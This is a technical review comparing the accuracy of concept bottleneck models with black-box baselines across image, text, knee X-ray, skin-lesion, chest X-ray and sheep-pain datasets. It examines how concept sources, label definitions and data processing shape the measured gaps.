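The method trains a two-layer network on the backbone's features as the black-box baseline. It then builds the CBM from a pool of 8,192 unnamed sparse autoencoder units, adding one at a time, each chosen to explain baseline outputs that the CBM still misses. It stops when the CBM matches the baseline on validation images or no longer improves. An automated agent then names the chosen units. The table gives the gap for continuous scores and for yes/no values.

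| Dataset | Classes | Concepts, continuous | Gap, continuous | Concepts, yes/no | Gap, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 7 | 447 | 2.2 points | 465 | 4.6 points |
| Imagenette | 10 | 34 | −0.3 points | 90 | −0.1 points |
| Dogs-10 | 10 | 37 | 1.8 points | 89 | −0.3 points |
| Machines-15 | 15 | 110 | −0.3 points | 141 | 0.9 points |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 20 | 76 | 0.3 points | 79 | 1.2 points |
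| Flowers-102 | 102 | 166 | −1.1 points | 335 | −0.7 points |

The paper shows the baseline accuracies only in a chart, so readers can only estimate these gaps as percentages of baseline accuracy.

With continuous scores, the CBM seems to lose about two points of accuracy when classes are similar. The yes/no version removes that difference, though it uses more than twice as many concepts. The test set is also small. With ImageNet's usual 50 validation photographs per class, Dogs-10 has 500, so a 1.8-point gap amounts to nine photographs. On the separate validation photographs, the CBM had matched the baseline by the time it stopped adding concepts.

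Because the method keeps adding concepts while an accuracy gap remains, harder tasks should need more of them. The dog breeds needed 37 concepts, hardly more than the 34 for Imagenette. Seven kinds of skin lesion needed 447, far more than the 166 for 102 kinds of flower. Stammer and colleagues attribute the high number for skin lesions to difficult, unevenly sized classes and a weak baseline.

The source of the concepts affected the gap more than similarity or class count did. When the autoencoder had learned its units only from general web images, the gap on skin lesions was 12.4 points. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on the task reduced this gap to 2.2 points and changed the gap on flowers from 1.9 to −1.1 points. Fine-tuning also trains the units to preserve the baseline's predictions, so part of the improvement may come from information about the label that the names later given to the units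 do not describe.

Randomly chosen units show a similar contrast. About 230 of them beat the baseline by 1.0 point on flowers, while about 430 left a gap of 11.7 points on skin lesions.

### Text classification with few classes

Text datasets often have only a few classes. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write concepts for each class and used a sentence-embedding model to score how well each text matched them. They trained a language model, RoBERTa, to reproduce the scores and added a sparse linear layer to predict the label. The baseline was RoBERTa fine-tuned directly on the labels.

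| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Baseline accuracy | Gap | Gap as share of baseline accuracy | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 208 | 94.62% | 4.50 points | 4.8% | 0.55 points |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 248 | 97.78% | 4.66 points | 4.8% | −0.28 points |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 216 | 95.08% | 4.99 points | 5.2% | 0.55 points |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 476 | 99.17% | 0.86 points | 0.9% | −0.11 points |

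Before correction, the gaps on datasets with two to four classes are about as large as the label-free CBM's gap on ImageNet. DBpedia has the most classes and the smallest gap, but it is also the easiest task, with a baseline error rate below 1%. The CBM still makes twice as many errors as the baseline on DBpedia, the same ratio as on AG News.

The correction nearly eliminates the gap, but it uses each training text's class label. It sets a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT wrote that concept for a different class. For example, if ChatGPT listed "strong acting" for positive reviews, that concept's target score becomes zero for a negative film review that praises the acting. Any score above zero then identifies the class, so the concept layer learns to classify reviews as well as describe them. The corrected gaps are therefore weak evidence about whether the concepts are sufficient.

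Sun and colleagues also tested a version of two earlier methods in which the language model Llama 3 labels the concepts in 1,000 texts per dataset. They state that their uncorrected model performs significantly better, but in their results it scored lower on three of the four datasets. The Llama 3 version's accuracy gaps were 1.9 points on SST2, 2.4 on Yelp, 5.4 on AG News and 0.7 on DBpedia.

Small accuracy differences on SST2 are weak evidence because its test set is small. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024), an earlier version of the work, lists 1,821 test reviews, so the corrected gap of 0.55 points amounts to ten reviews. On DBpedia, which has 70,000 test texts, the uncorrected gap of 0.86 points means about 600 more errors.

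Stammer and colleagues obtained much smaller gaps with their own method and a frozen Gemma language model. On AG News, the gap was 0.2 points with about 94 concepts and a baseline of 90.5%. On PubMed-20k, where the task is to sort sentences from medical abstracts into five roles, the gap was close to zero with 100 concepts and a baseline of 76.1%. When they kept the same five classes but replaced the PubMed baseline with a small language model that received only a prompt, the baseline's accuracy was 27.9%, and the CBM beat it by 15.9 points.

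### Changing only the number of classes

None of these experiments trained the same CBM on increasing numbers of classes from one dataset with everything else fixed. The ImageNet subsets of Stammer and colleagues have 10, 15 and 20 classes, but they also differ in the kinds of object they contain.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come closest to isolating the effect of the number of classes, since both have 50,000 training images of the same small size. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the gap was larger on CIFAR-100 for six of the nine CBM designs, and the average gap rose from 1.3 to 2.2 points. The error of the baseline, a linear probe, rose proportionally more, from 11.5% to 30.2%, so the average gap was smaller relative to the baseline's error on CIFAR-100.

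Results for the label-free CBM are inconsistent. Its gap rose from 2.4 to 5.0 points in the original experiment, but fell from 1.2 to 1.0 when Zhao and colleagues ran it on the same type of backbone. With the larger backbone in *DCBM*, it rose from 0.8 to 3.6. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) reports gaps of 0.2 and 0.1 points for its own design, which builds concepts by decomposing the backbone's features.

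Even CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ in more than the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class instead of 5,000, and most CBM designs give it a longer concept list. A cleaner experiment would draw random subsets of 10, 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes, keep the concept list and the number of images per class fixed, and retrain both the CBM and its baseline on each subset. Repeating it with subsets of similar classes would separate the effect of similarity from that of class count.

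## Knee X-rays: grading arthritis from clinical signs

On the knee X-ray task of Koh and colleagues, which has only four possible labels, their concept bottleneck models made slightly smaller errors than the unconstrained network. The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of people who had knee arthritis or a high risk of developing it. Koh and colleagues used the first visit and the follow-ups at 12, 24, 36 and 48 months. Each of their 36,369 observations is one knee of one patient at one visit. They split the 4,172 patients at random, so no patient appears in both the training and the test data. The test set has 11,320 observations from 1,295 patients.

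The ten concepts describe five features, each on the inner and outer sides of the knee: narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs on the thigh bone, bone spurs on the shin bone, and sclerosis (abnormally dense bone) on each of the two bones. Radiologists graded these signs for individual X-rays, so each image has its own concept labels, unlike with the voted bird attributes. The target label comes from the Kellgren–Lawrence (KL) grade, the standard scale for how severe the arthritis looks on an X-ray.

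### The errors measured in 2020

The concept predictor g was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and the label predictor f was a small three-layer network. Both predicted continuous values, so a predicted grade could be 1.3. The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE) for the grade, with two standard deviations over repeated training runs.

| Model | RMSE | Gap to the standard model |
|---|---|---|
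| Independent CBM | 0.435 ± 0.024 | −0.006 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 ± 0.004 | −0.023 |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 ± 0.004 | −0.023 |
| Standard model (black-box baseline) | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 0 |
| Standard model without the narrow layer | 0.443 ± 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Multitask network | 0.425 ± 0.010 | −0.016 |

The grades run from 0 to 3, and a difference of 0.023 is about one fortieth of a grade. If every prediction were a whole number and never missed by more than one grade, an RMSE of 0.441 would mean that the model misgraded 19.4% of knees, and an RMSE of 0.418 would mean that it misgraded 17.5%. The sequential and joint CBMs would then misgrade about two fewer knees in a hundred.

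That advantage is larger than the variation between training runs, but the independent CBM's errors vary by four times its lead. These spreads also exclude uncertainty from the choice of test patients. The test set includes multiple X-rays of some patients, which are not independent, so it is less informative than 11,320 observations would suggest. It is safer to conclude from the table that bottlenecks did not measurably reduce accuracy than that they improved it. The multitask network also beat the baseline, which suggests that the sign labels helped with or without a bottleneck.

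### The signs define the grade

Radiologists assign the KL grade from the same signs that serve as concepts. *Risk factors associated with knee osteoarthritis severity* (2026), a clinical study, gives the criteria for grades 1 to 4. A knee with no visible signs is grade 0.

| KL grade | What the radiologist sees | Value in the 2020 task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No signs of arthritis | 0 |
| 1 | Doubtful narrowing, possible bone spurs | 0 |
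| 2 | Definite bone spurs, possible narrowing | 1 |
| 3 | Moderate narrowing, definite bone spurs, some sclerosis, possible deformity | 2 |
| 4 | Large bone spurs, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis, definite deformity | 3 |

The independence assumption holds almost by definition for KL grades because a grade is little more than a summary of the signs, whereas a bird's species does not depend on a list of attributes.

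The predictor that Margeloiu and colleagues gave the true values of all ten signs had an RMSE of 0.16. With that as an estimate of the best error the signs allow, the joint model's gap splits as

(0.16 − 0.441) + (0.418 − 0.16) = −0.281 + 0.258 = −0.023.

The first term, the information term, is strongly negative, so no part of the gap comes from missing concepts. Most of the second term, the prediction term, must come from g. Koh and colleagues standardised the signs, so always predicting the average would give an RMSE of about 1 per sign. Their CBMs achieved 0.53 to 0.54, which leaves nearly 30% of the variation in the signs unexplained.

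The information term is negative because the radiologists' sign grades contain more information about the KL grade than the network can extract from the X-ray. This may be partly because sign grades and KL grades are both human judgements. When a spur is faint, a radiologist has reason to assign KL grade 2 if they call it definite and KL grade 1 if they call it doubtful. The sign label records that call, which the X-ray alone doesn't determine.

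Readers also compared X-rays from different visits. Two readers graded each X-ray, and a third could step in if they disagreed about whether the KL grade was below 2 or how it had changed over time. The final grade can therefore reflect other X-rays of the same knee, which are not given to the model.

So some of the error in every row of the 2020 table is noise in the grades. *Early pre-radiographic structural pathology precedes the onset of accelerated knee osteoarthritis*, another study based on OAI data, reports a weighted kappa of 0.70 to 0.80 for readers who graded the same X-rays twice. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 would mean the readers gave each X-ray the same grade both times.

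### How the data processing favours the concepts

Ten signs predict the KL grade so well partly because of how the grade is defined, and partly because Koh and colleagues made three choices about the data that favour the bottleneck. They explain these choices in an appendix but did not measure their effect on the accuracy gap, so the effects described here are inferences.

The first choice was how to handle missing sign labels. OAI readers graded joint space narrowing for everyone, but they graded the other signs only in patients who had a KL grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit. For all other patients, Koh and colleagues set those signs to zero, following an earlier analysis of the same data. These patients' knees all have a KL grade of 0 or 1, so a zero that replaces a missing label always goes with a low KL grade.

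Suppose that 100 knees have a small bone spur, 60 of them with a KL grade of 0 or 1 and 40 with grade 2. If readers had scored every spur, the best guess for these knees would be the lower category, which would be wrong for 40 of them. Now suppose that 50 of the 60 belong to patients whose spurs nobody scored. Their spur labels are set to zero, which groups them with the many spur-free knees, for which the lower category is already the best guess. Of the 50 knees that still have a recorded spur, 40 have grade 2, so the best guess becomes grade 2 and is wrong for only ten. The missing scores have made the recorded concepts more complete, in the sense that they predict the grade more accurately.

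This probably makes g's task harder, because g must output zero for a visible spur in an unscored patient and a higher value for an identical spur in a scored patient. Filling in zeros therefore moves some of the error from the information term to the prediction term.

Koh and colleagues' second choice was to merge KL grades 0 and 1, because most knees in both grades now had zeros for the same signs and the concepts could not distinguish them. If the two grades were equally common and no sign separated them, the best prediction for each knee would be halfway between the grades, with an error of 0.5. That is more than the baseline's error over the whole test set. Narrowing scores, which exist for everyone, would reduce this error somewhat.

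An unconstrained network can look for faint spurs in the X-ray itself, so keeping five grades would probably have moved the gap in its favour. The size of that shift is hard to estimate because people also struggle with this distinction; *ClinNet* (2026) describes disagreement between readers as most evident around grade 1. Merging the grades must have made the task easier for the baseline too.

The third choice was to drop eight of the 18 available signs: cysts in either bone, wear of the shin bone and calcium deposits in the cartilage, each counted separately for the two sides of the knee. Each of the eight was absent from at least 95% of the training data. Koh and colleagues found that there were too few examples to predict these signs accurately, and that including them made the grade predictions worse.

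Dropping signs cannot raise completeness in the strict sense, because an ideal predictor given the true values could ignore any that did not help. Dropping them may have lowered completeness slightly, since the criteria for grades 3 and 4 include deformity, but the error from the remaining ten signs was only 0.16, so any such loss was small. The improvement came from the prediction term, because f no longer received eight unreliable inputs. The choice still favours the CBM, since the researchers shaped its concept list partly by how well it predicted the grade.

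In a smaller adjustment, Koh and colleagues cut off the decimals that appear in some narrowing scores, such as 1.2 or 1.4. The decimals record change between visits, and g would have had to predict them from a single X-ray, which does not show that change.

A stricter test could keep all five KL grades and use only patients whose signs the readers had scored. The signs would then have real values for knees of every grade, and the result would show how much of the CBM's advantage depends on the first two choices.

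### Later results on knee X-rays

Later studies have not confirmed the negative gap. Margeloiu and colleagues reproduced the CBM errors in 2021 but did not report a black-box baseline. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) treated the four grades as separate classes and turned the ten signs into 40 yes/no concepts. It compared strategies for choosing which concepts a person should check, but did not compare CBMs with unconstrained networks.

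Many other knee systems use the signs without a bottleneck. *Automatic Grading of Individual Knee Osteoarthritis Features in Plain Radiographs* (Tiulpin and Saarakkala, 2020) predicts six sign grades and the KL grade side by side. *VL-OrdinalFormer* (2026) uses text descriptions of narrowing, spurs and sclerosis to guide training, but the grade does not have to pass through them. The accuracy of such systems therefore does not show how much a bottleneck lowers accuracy.

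*Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent equivalent of a CBM. It uses 8,260 OAI X-rays and keeps all five KL grades. Separate networks measure the joint space, grade the bone spurs and detect sclerosis, and their outputs form a list of 50 numbers. A classifier made of decision trees predicts the grade from this list alone. A second, hybrid model also receives features taken directly from the image, which gives it a side channel.

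The table reports accuracy and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises an error by the square of its distance from the true grade.

| Model | Accuracy | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on the 50 measurements | 54.0% | 0.629 |
| Hybrid of measurements and image | 66.4% | 0.844 |

The model restricted to measurements is 12.4 points less accurate than the hybrid. This is not the usual accuracy gap, because Irfan and colleagues did not train a network on the images alone. Published results allow a rough comparison. *Morphology-Aware KOA Classification* (2025) lists nine OAI results, most of them from end-to-end networks, and uses training, validation and test sets of the same sizes as Irfan and colleagues. Accuracy rises from 53.4% for a 2016 model to 69.6% for one from 2019 and 80.8% for the paper's own. The decision trees are only slightly more accurate than the oldest model and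 26.8 points less accurate than the newest, though the models also differ in backbone and training.

Irfan and colleagues attribute the weaker result to their limited summary of the X-ray rather than to an inherent loss of accuracy in interpretable models. Their measurements give this some support. The spur grades agreed only moderately with the specialists' (an average kappa of 0.38 over four sites, and 0.10 at the worst site), and the sclerosis detector had an AUC of 61%, not far above guessing. The networks had learned from only 400 to 500 annotated X-rays per sign, whereas Koh and colleagues had 21,340 training observations with sign labels. Much of the shortfall therefore probably comes from the prediction term. Separating grades 0 and 1 also makes the task harder. Measuring how much each factor contributes would require a classifier given the specialists' own sign grades.

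Joint space measurements alone gave the decision trees a QWK of 0.610. Adding spurs raised it by only 0.018, and sclerosis by less than 0.001. Grade 2 on the KL scale requires definite bone spurs but only possible joint space narrowing, so the small gain from spurs more likely reflects how poorly the system measures them than how radiologists grade. Irfan and colleagues instead interpret the order of these contributions as a match with how radiologists use the scale, and describe grades 2 to 4 as defined by progressive loss of joint space.

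The hybrid also relied on narrowing to recognise severe arthritis. When the researchers set the joint space measurements to zero, the share of grade 4 knees it identified fell from 88% to 0%, and the share of grade 3 knees fell from 76% to 19%. With all 50 measurements set to zero, its QWK was still 0.745, well above the decision trees' 0.629 with every measurement available. The side channel therefore contains much of the information behind the hybrid's accuracy, so the hybrid's QWK of 0.844 does not show that the measured signs are enough to grade a knee.

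## Skin lesions and chest X-rays

Arthritis grades summarise the signs on a knee X-ray, so the ten signs that Koh and colleagues used as concepts almost determine the label. Most skin diseases have no such definition, and different diseases can have the same description. In *DermKG*, Huang, Li and Lin (2026) measured how much a dermatologist's description of a lesion reveals about the diagnosis, using classifiers that received only the description. Even with a perfect description, no such classifier could identify the correct disease among 113 for more than 38.9% of their images.

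### Where skin concepts come from

Derm7pt is a collection of skin-lesion images labelled with the seven-point checklist, which doctors use to spot melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Four of the criteria have three levels. The pigment network, a mesh of brown lines, can be absent, typical or atypical, while pigmentation, streaks, and dots and globules can each be absent, regular or irregular. The other three (blue-whitish veil, vascular structures and regression structures) are absent or present.

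*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) reports mean concept AUCs of 82.2% and 84.9% for two models that predict these criteria. The AUCs count every level above "absent" as present, so a model can score well by detecting pigment networks without distinguishing typical from atypical ones. Only an atypical network is a warning sign, so a high AUC does not show that a model can apply the checklist.

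SkinCon has a broader vocabulary, with 48 descriptors such as "papule" (a small bump), "scale" and "ulcer". Dermatologists marked these on photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, which covers many skin diseases and skin types. Huang and colleagues used 3,230 of the photographs, which have an average of 3.1 descriptors each.

For HAM10000 and ISIC, two collections of dermoscopy images (magnified views of the skin), researchers often use concepts that a language model proposes and a vision-language model scores, or units from a sparse autoencoder. The resulting concepts can be very different from the terms clinicians use. In an ISIC example from De Santis and colleagues, the concept that contributed most to VLG-CBM's melanoma prediction was "cancer", which nearly restates the diagnosis. DN-CBM also predicted melanoma, and its top concepts were "magnesium" and "ted".

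### How much the descriptors reveal

Huang and colleagues found their ceiling of 38.9% by grouping images with identical descriptors and guessing the most common disease in each group. This estimates B, the best accuracy possible from true concepts. The 3,230 images have only 813 different lists of descriptors, and 11.1% of the images share one list, "plaque" and "erythema" (a raised patch and redness). A better concept predictor could not separate the diseases within such a group.

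The ceiling is probably too high for new patients, because Huang and colleagues computed it on the same images they used to choose the guesses. The guess for each list is right for at least one image, even if the diagnoses are random, so the 813 lists guarantee 813 correct guesses, or 25.2% of the images. On separate test images, the best classifier given the true descriptors identified the disease in only 19.0% of cases. It might have done better with more training data, so B probably lies between 19.0% and 38.9%.

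It is unclear whether an unconstrained model can beat that. *SkinFlow* (2026) reports 29.2% accuracy on Fitzpatrick17k for a vision-language model specialised in skin disease. If that figure is taken at face value, the information term, U − B, would lie between −9.7 and 10.2 points. The two papers use different test protocols, so this range is only a rough guide. Low accuracy from descriptors alone does not prove that a bottleneck reduces accuracy, because the photographs are also hard to diagnose.

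Broader labels are easier to predict, and the ceiling rose to 77.6% when Huang and colleagues sorted the diseases into nine categories. But 65.1% of the images are of inflammatory conditions, so a classifier could reach 65.1% accuracy by always predicting that category, without using any descriptors.

### Why accuracy misleads when disease is rare

Suppose 20 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas. A model that labels every lesion benign is 98% accurate but detects no melanomas. Another model detects 15 of them but also flags 60 benign lesions, so its accuracy is only 93.5%. If the first model were the black-box baseline and the second the CBM, the baseline would be 4.5 points more accurate.

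Balanced accuracy avoids this by computing accuracy separately for each class and averaging the results. The first model scores 50% and the second 84.4%. AUC also does not depend on how common the disease is, but it can be high even when many of the flagged cases are false alarms. In this example, only 15 of the 75 lesions the second model flags are melanomas.

The nine-category task shows the same reversal in real data. Huang and colleagues compared logistic regression with a graph neural network that they trained to give more weight to rare categories. Both models received the true descriptors.

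| | Logistic regression | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.4% | 52.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 25.7% | 39.3% |
| Inflammatory conditions identified | 92.4% | 60.5% |
| Melanomas identified | 33.3% | 47.6% |

The graph network is 15 points worse on one measure and 14 points better on the other. The test set probably contains only about 20 melanomas, so the difference in the last row comes from about three images. Missing information also limits both models. In the researchers' error analysis, 70.8% of the misclassified images had exactly the same descriptors as a training image from the category the model wrongly chose.

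### Gaps on skin-lesion images

The gaps that Zhao and colleagues measured on HAM10000 depend heavily on the CBM design. They are differences in overall accuracy, so they do not show how well the models recognise the rarer diagnoses.

On the ISIC skin task, Stammer and colleagues narrowed the gap to 2.2 points of balanced accuracy by tuning the pool of concepts to skin images. The tuned model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its final accuracy, whereas 27 or fewer were enough on three of their everyday image datasets. DN-CBM had a smaller gap on the skin task but used about ten times as many concepts.

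These comparisons use the same backbone for both models, but their concepts come from language models or network features rather than from dermatologists' annotations. They therefore measure the accuracy lost by adding a bottleneck but don't show how much is lost by limiting a model to clinical vocabulary.

Models trained on dermatologists' labels often also use information outside those labels to make predictions. Wang, Hou and Chen (2024) wrote in *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* that models limited to annotated concepts were less accurate than black boxes, so they added unnamed concepts to the annotated ones. Their model reached 88.2% accuracy on Derm7pt and 80.0% on SkinCon. Because it used the unnamed concepts too, these figures do not show how accurate a model could be with only Derm7pt's checklist or SkinCon's descriptors.

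Wang, Hou and Chen's model reached a concept accuracy of 91.4% on SkinCon, but a model that answered "absent" for all 48 descriptors would be right 93.5% of the time on the images that Huang and colleagues used. Wang, Hou and Chen may have used a shorter list with fewer absent values, which would lower the 93.5% figure. Their concept AUC of 82.1% is better evidence that their model had learned to recognise the descriptors.

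### Concepts taken from X-ray reports

Having radiologists annotate thousands of chest X-rays is expensive, but most X-rays already come with a written report. The two large public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, use software to turn these reports into labels. CheXpert has 224,316 X-rays and labels for 14 observations, including fractures, fluid in the lungs and "no finding".

A report does not list everything the X-ray shows. A radiologist looking for pneumonia may not mention an old rib fracture, and the software then leaves the fracture label blank. In their CheXpert experiment, Furby and colleagues followed a convention that turns blank labels into "absent" and uncertain ones into "present". A visible fracture can therefore be labelled "absent", while pneumonia may be labelled "present" because the radiologist could not rule it out.

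These errors affect both training and testing. If reports mention only 60 of 100 visible fractures, a model that finds all 100 appears to raise 40 false alarms. CheXpert partly avoids this problem in its official test set, where eight radiologists labelled 668 X-rays directly. But a model trained on the report labels still learns which findings radiologists tend to mention, as well as which are visible. Furby and colleagues' CBM had a concept accuracy of 75.2%.

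### A bottleneck that beat its baseline on MIMIC-CXR

In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) report a large negative gap. They used phrase lists written by radiologists to extract 11 concepts and six labels from each report. The concepts include "mass", "opacities" and "enlarged heart", and the labels include pneumonia, cardiac failure and suspected malignancy. An InceptionV3 network predicts the probability of each concept from the X-ray.

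Their label predictor, XpertCausal, reverses the usual direction. It first models how diseases produce findings, using a rule called noisy-OR:

P(finding | diseases) = 1 − (1 − a) × Π (1 − wⱼ)

Here a is the chance of seeing the finding without any of the diseases, wⱼ is the strength of the link from disease j to the finding, and the product runs over the diseases that are present. Suppose a is 0.05 for opacities, and the links from pneumonia and cardiac failure are 0.3 and 0.4. The chance of opacities is then 5% with neither disease, 33.5% with pneumonia alone and 60.1% with both. XpertCausal uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of every possible combination of diseases given the predicted concepts.

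A radiologist decided which links XpertCausal could contain, and training adjusted their strengths. The model had an AUC of 79.7%, compared with 76.3% for a version that could learn any link. XpertXAI, an earlier design that applies a decision tree to the same concepts, reached 73.6%. An ordinary InceptionV3 trained directly on the labels reached 68.3%, so the accuracy gap is −11.4 points for XpertCausal and −5.3 for XpertXAI.

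The bottleneck itself is unlikely to explain this lead, because it cannot add information that the X-ray lacks. The concept labels gave the CBMs 11 extra pieces of information about every training image. A network without a bottleneck might have gained just as much from training on both concepts and labels, but Rafferty and colleagues did not test one. The baseline may also have been poorly tuned. Rafferty and colleagues gave rare concepts extra weight when training the concept predictor, but they do not say whether they did the same for the baseline's labels.

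All three CBMs share one concept predictor, so the 6.1-point difference between XpertCausal and XpertXAI comes from the label predictor. This comparison is better controlled than the one with the baseline, and it shows that a poor choice of label predictor can lower performance by several points even with the same concepts.

The CBMs also benefit from having their concepts and labels taken from the same report. In one of the paper's examples, the words "hilar mass" produce two concepts, "mass" and "irregular hilum/mediastinum", and the radiologist's table links both strongly to suspected malignancy. If the radiologist had not mentioned the mass, both concepts would be missing, and probably the diagnosis too. The true concepts therefore predict these labels better than they would predict a diagnosis from a biopsy or a later scan.

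Rafferty and colleagues also removed many normal X-rays before splitting the data into training and test sets. This made diseases more common in the test set than in the original collection, so the model's good calibration (the match between its predicted probabilities and how often it is right) may not hold for ordinary patients.

### Diagnoses defined by a rule

Some chest and skin experiments compute the diagnosis directly from the concepts. Furby and colleagues used "no finding" as the label, which is true when none of the listed diseases is present. Because the true concepts determine this label, B is 100% and missing concepts cannot reduce accuracy.

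In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to classify both kinds of image. Their model classifies a chest X-ray as abnormal if it detects at least one finding, and a skin lesion as melanoma if it detects at least two of seven signs.

Errors in detecting individual signs affect some of these rules more than others. Suppose a model wrongly reports each absent sign in 5% of images, with independent errors. If any one of 13 findings is enough to call a chest X-ray abnormal, the model will call 49% of healthy chests abnormal. If the rule for skin lesions requires at least two of seven signs, the model will raise a false alarm for only 4.4% of lesions that have none. The prediction term can therefore be large even when the concept set is complete.

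Fang and colleagues measured how well their model predicted the concepts, but did not compare its diagnoses with those of an unconstrained network. Their model's average F1 score was 63% for the skin signs and 39% for the chest findings. An ordinary concept bottleneck model also scored 39% on the chest findings, so the low score is not specific to their design.

### Sheep in pain: three models under one protocol

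A veterinary study gives a better-controlled comparison. In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) trained models to recognise pain in photographs of sheep. The models' concepts are eight states of the ears, eyes and nose from a published pain scale, such as "ear rotated" and "eye partly closed". The dataset has 334 images of sheep without pain, 126 with moderate pain and 24 with severe pain.

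Always answering "no pain" would be right for 69% of these images, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa as their main measure:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A model that always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0. All the models used the same ResNet-18 backbone, training budget and five-fold cross-validation.

| Model | Kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
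| Concept bottleneck | 0.524 ± 0.077 | 80.4% |
| Image features combined with text descriptions of the signs | 0.578 ± 0.084 | 81.4% |
| Image features only | 0.609 ± 0.046 | 83.1% |

The bottleneck trails the other models by 0.054 and 0.085. The ± ranges, which show standard deviations across the five folds, overlap, and Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán do not claim that the differences are statistically significant. The model with text descriptions appeared to explain its predictions, but removing a description changed its score for the predicted class by only about 0.0001, so in practice it was nearly as unconstrained as the model that used only image features.

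The scale assigns a pain level to each state of a face part, and the correct label for an image is the highest level among its annotated parts. The true states therefore determine the label, so missing concepts cannot explain the gap. It must come from errors in predicting the states or in fitting the label predictor.

A strict bottleneck may also reduce kappa by more than 0.085. The CBM combines information from neighbouring face parts before it scores each one, so its score for an eye also depends on the ears and nose. Without this step, concept accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.1%, but kappa fell to 0.446. The model that used only image features also lacked this step, and its kappa was 0.163 higher than that of the CBM without it.

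The CBM's pooled concept accuracy was 80.1%, lower than the 86.9% that would come from always naming the most common state of each face part. But that rule would never find a rare sign, whereas the CBM found 52.5% of rotated ears, 32.4% of flipped ears and 58.7% of partly closed eyes. The pooled figure is misleading because it shows neither that the CBM can find rare signs nor how many it misses.

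The nose concepts were worse. The most severe nose state occurs only once in the whole dataset, yet the model predicted it for six of the 11 noses in a sample of test images, and all six were relaxed. The label predictor had learned to treat this supposed sign of severe pain as evidence that the sheep was not in pain.

Pain predictions alone would not have revealed such errors. When the researchers trained the same bottleneck without concept labels, kappa was almost unchanged at 0.528, but concept accuracy fell to 10.9%.

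### Does a written checklist make the gap smaller?

The table lists the accuracy gaps for models without a side channel. The asterisk marks a comparison between models with different backbones. In every other row, each model and its baseline were tested on images from the same collection as their training images, so the gaps could differ at other hospitals or farms.

| Dataset and model | Classes | Concept source | Backbone | Baseline | Metric | Gap |
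|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, XpertCausal | 6 labels | 11 findings from reports | InceptionV3 | Same network without concepts | AUC | −11.4 points |
| MIMIC-CXR, XpertXAI | 6 labels | 11 findings from reports | InceptionV3 | Same network without concepts | AUC | −5.3 points |
| ISIC, tuned concept pool | 7 | 447 autoencoder units | CLIP-DINOiser | Two-layer network on the same features | Balanced accuracy | 2.2 points |
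| ISIC, untuned concept pool | 7 | 358 autoencoder units | CLIP-DINOiser | Two-layer network on the same features | Balanced accuracy | 12.4 points |
| HAM10000, label-free CBM | 7 | About 13 phrases from a language model | CLIP ResNet-50 | Linear probe | Accuracy | 9.6 points |
| Fitzpatrick17k, true descriptors only* | 113 | 48 dermatologists' descriptors | None | Vision-language model | Accuracy | −9.7 to 10.2 points |
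| Sheep faces, concept bottleneck | 3 | 8 signs from a pain scale | ResNet-18 | Image features only | Kappa | 0.085 |

Weak evidence suggests that the gap is smaller where a written rule links the signs to the diagnosis. The gap was slightly negative for the knee grades and clearly negative for the chest X-ray labels, but positive in most of the skin comparisons, where doctors may use cues that are not on any list. However, the chest result depends on a doubtful baseline and on shared reports, and the skin comparisons with matched backbones did not use dermatologists' concepts.

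The sheep study is a counterexample, since its labels follow a written scale exactly and the bottleneck still did worse. A written rule ensures that the true signs contain enough information to determine the label, but the model must also learn to detect those signs. Koh and colleagues had more than 21,000 training observations for their knee signs, whereas the sheep dataset contains only 34 flipped ears.

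The seven-point checklist helps doctors decide which lesions are suspicious, but it does not define melanoma, which a pathologist confirms by examining tissue. Researchers could therefore use Derm7pt to test directly whether cues missing from the checklist matter. They could train a CBM and a black-box baseline to predict the checklist result, then train both again on the confirmed diagnosis, using the same images, backbone and seven concepts. A larger accuracy gap on the confirmed diagnosis would be good evidence that the missing cues matter.

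## When bottleneck models beat unconstrained networks

In a few of the comparisons so far, including those on knee and chest X-rays, the CBM was more accurate than the unconstrained network. Four conditions favour the CBM: few or noisy training labels, test images that differ systematically from the training images, a person who corrects the concepts, and concept labels that the baseline never receives. The effects of the first three are harder to interpret because a CBM trained on human annotations always has the extra concept labels as well.

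### Few or noisy labels

Koh and colleagues retrained their models on random subsets of the data. On knee X-rays, the sequential CBM needed only about 25% of the data to match the standard model trained on all of it. The bottleneck helped little on bird images, where the joint CBM was slightly more accurate than the standard model when data was scarce, and the other CBMs were less accurate than both at every dataset size.

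A quarter of the knee training data is about 5,300 X-rays. Each has a grade and ten sign labels, for a total of about 59,000 labels, whereas the standard model learned from 21,340 grades. The CBM therefore needed fewer X-rays but more labels. Koh and colleagues argue that this can still be a good trade in medicine, because a doctor who is already examining an image can record the signs with little extra work.

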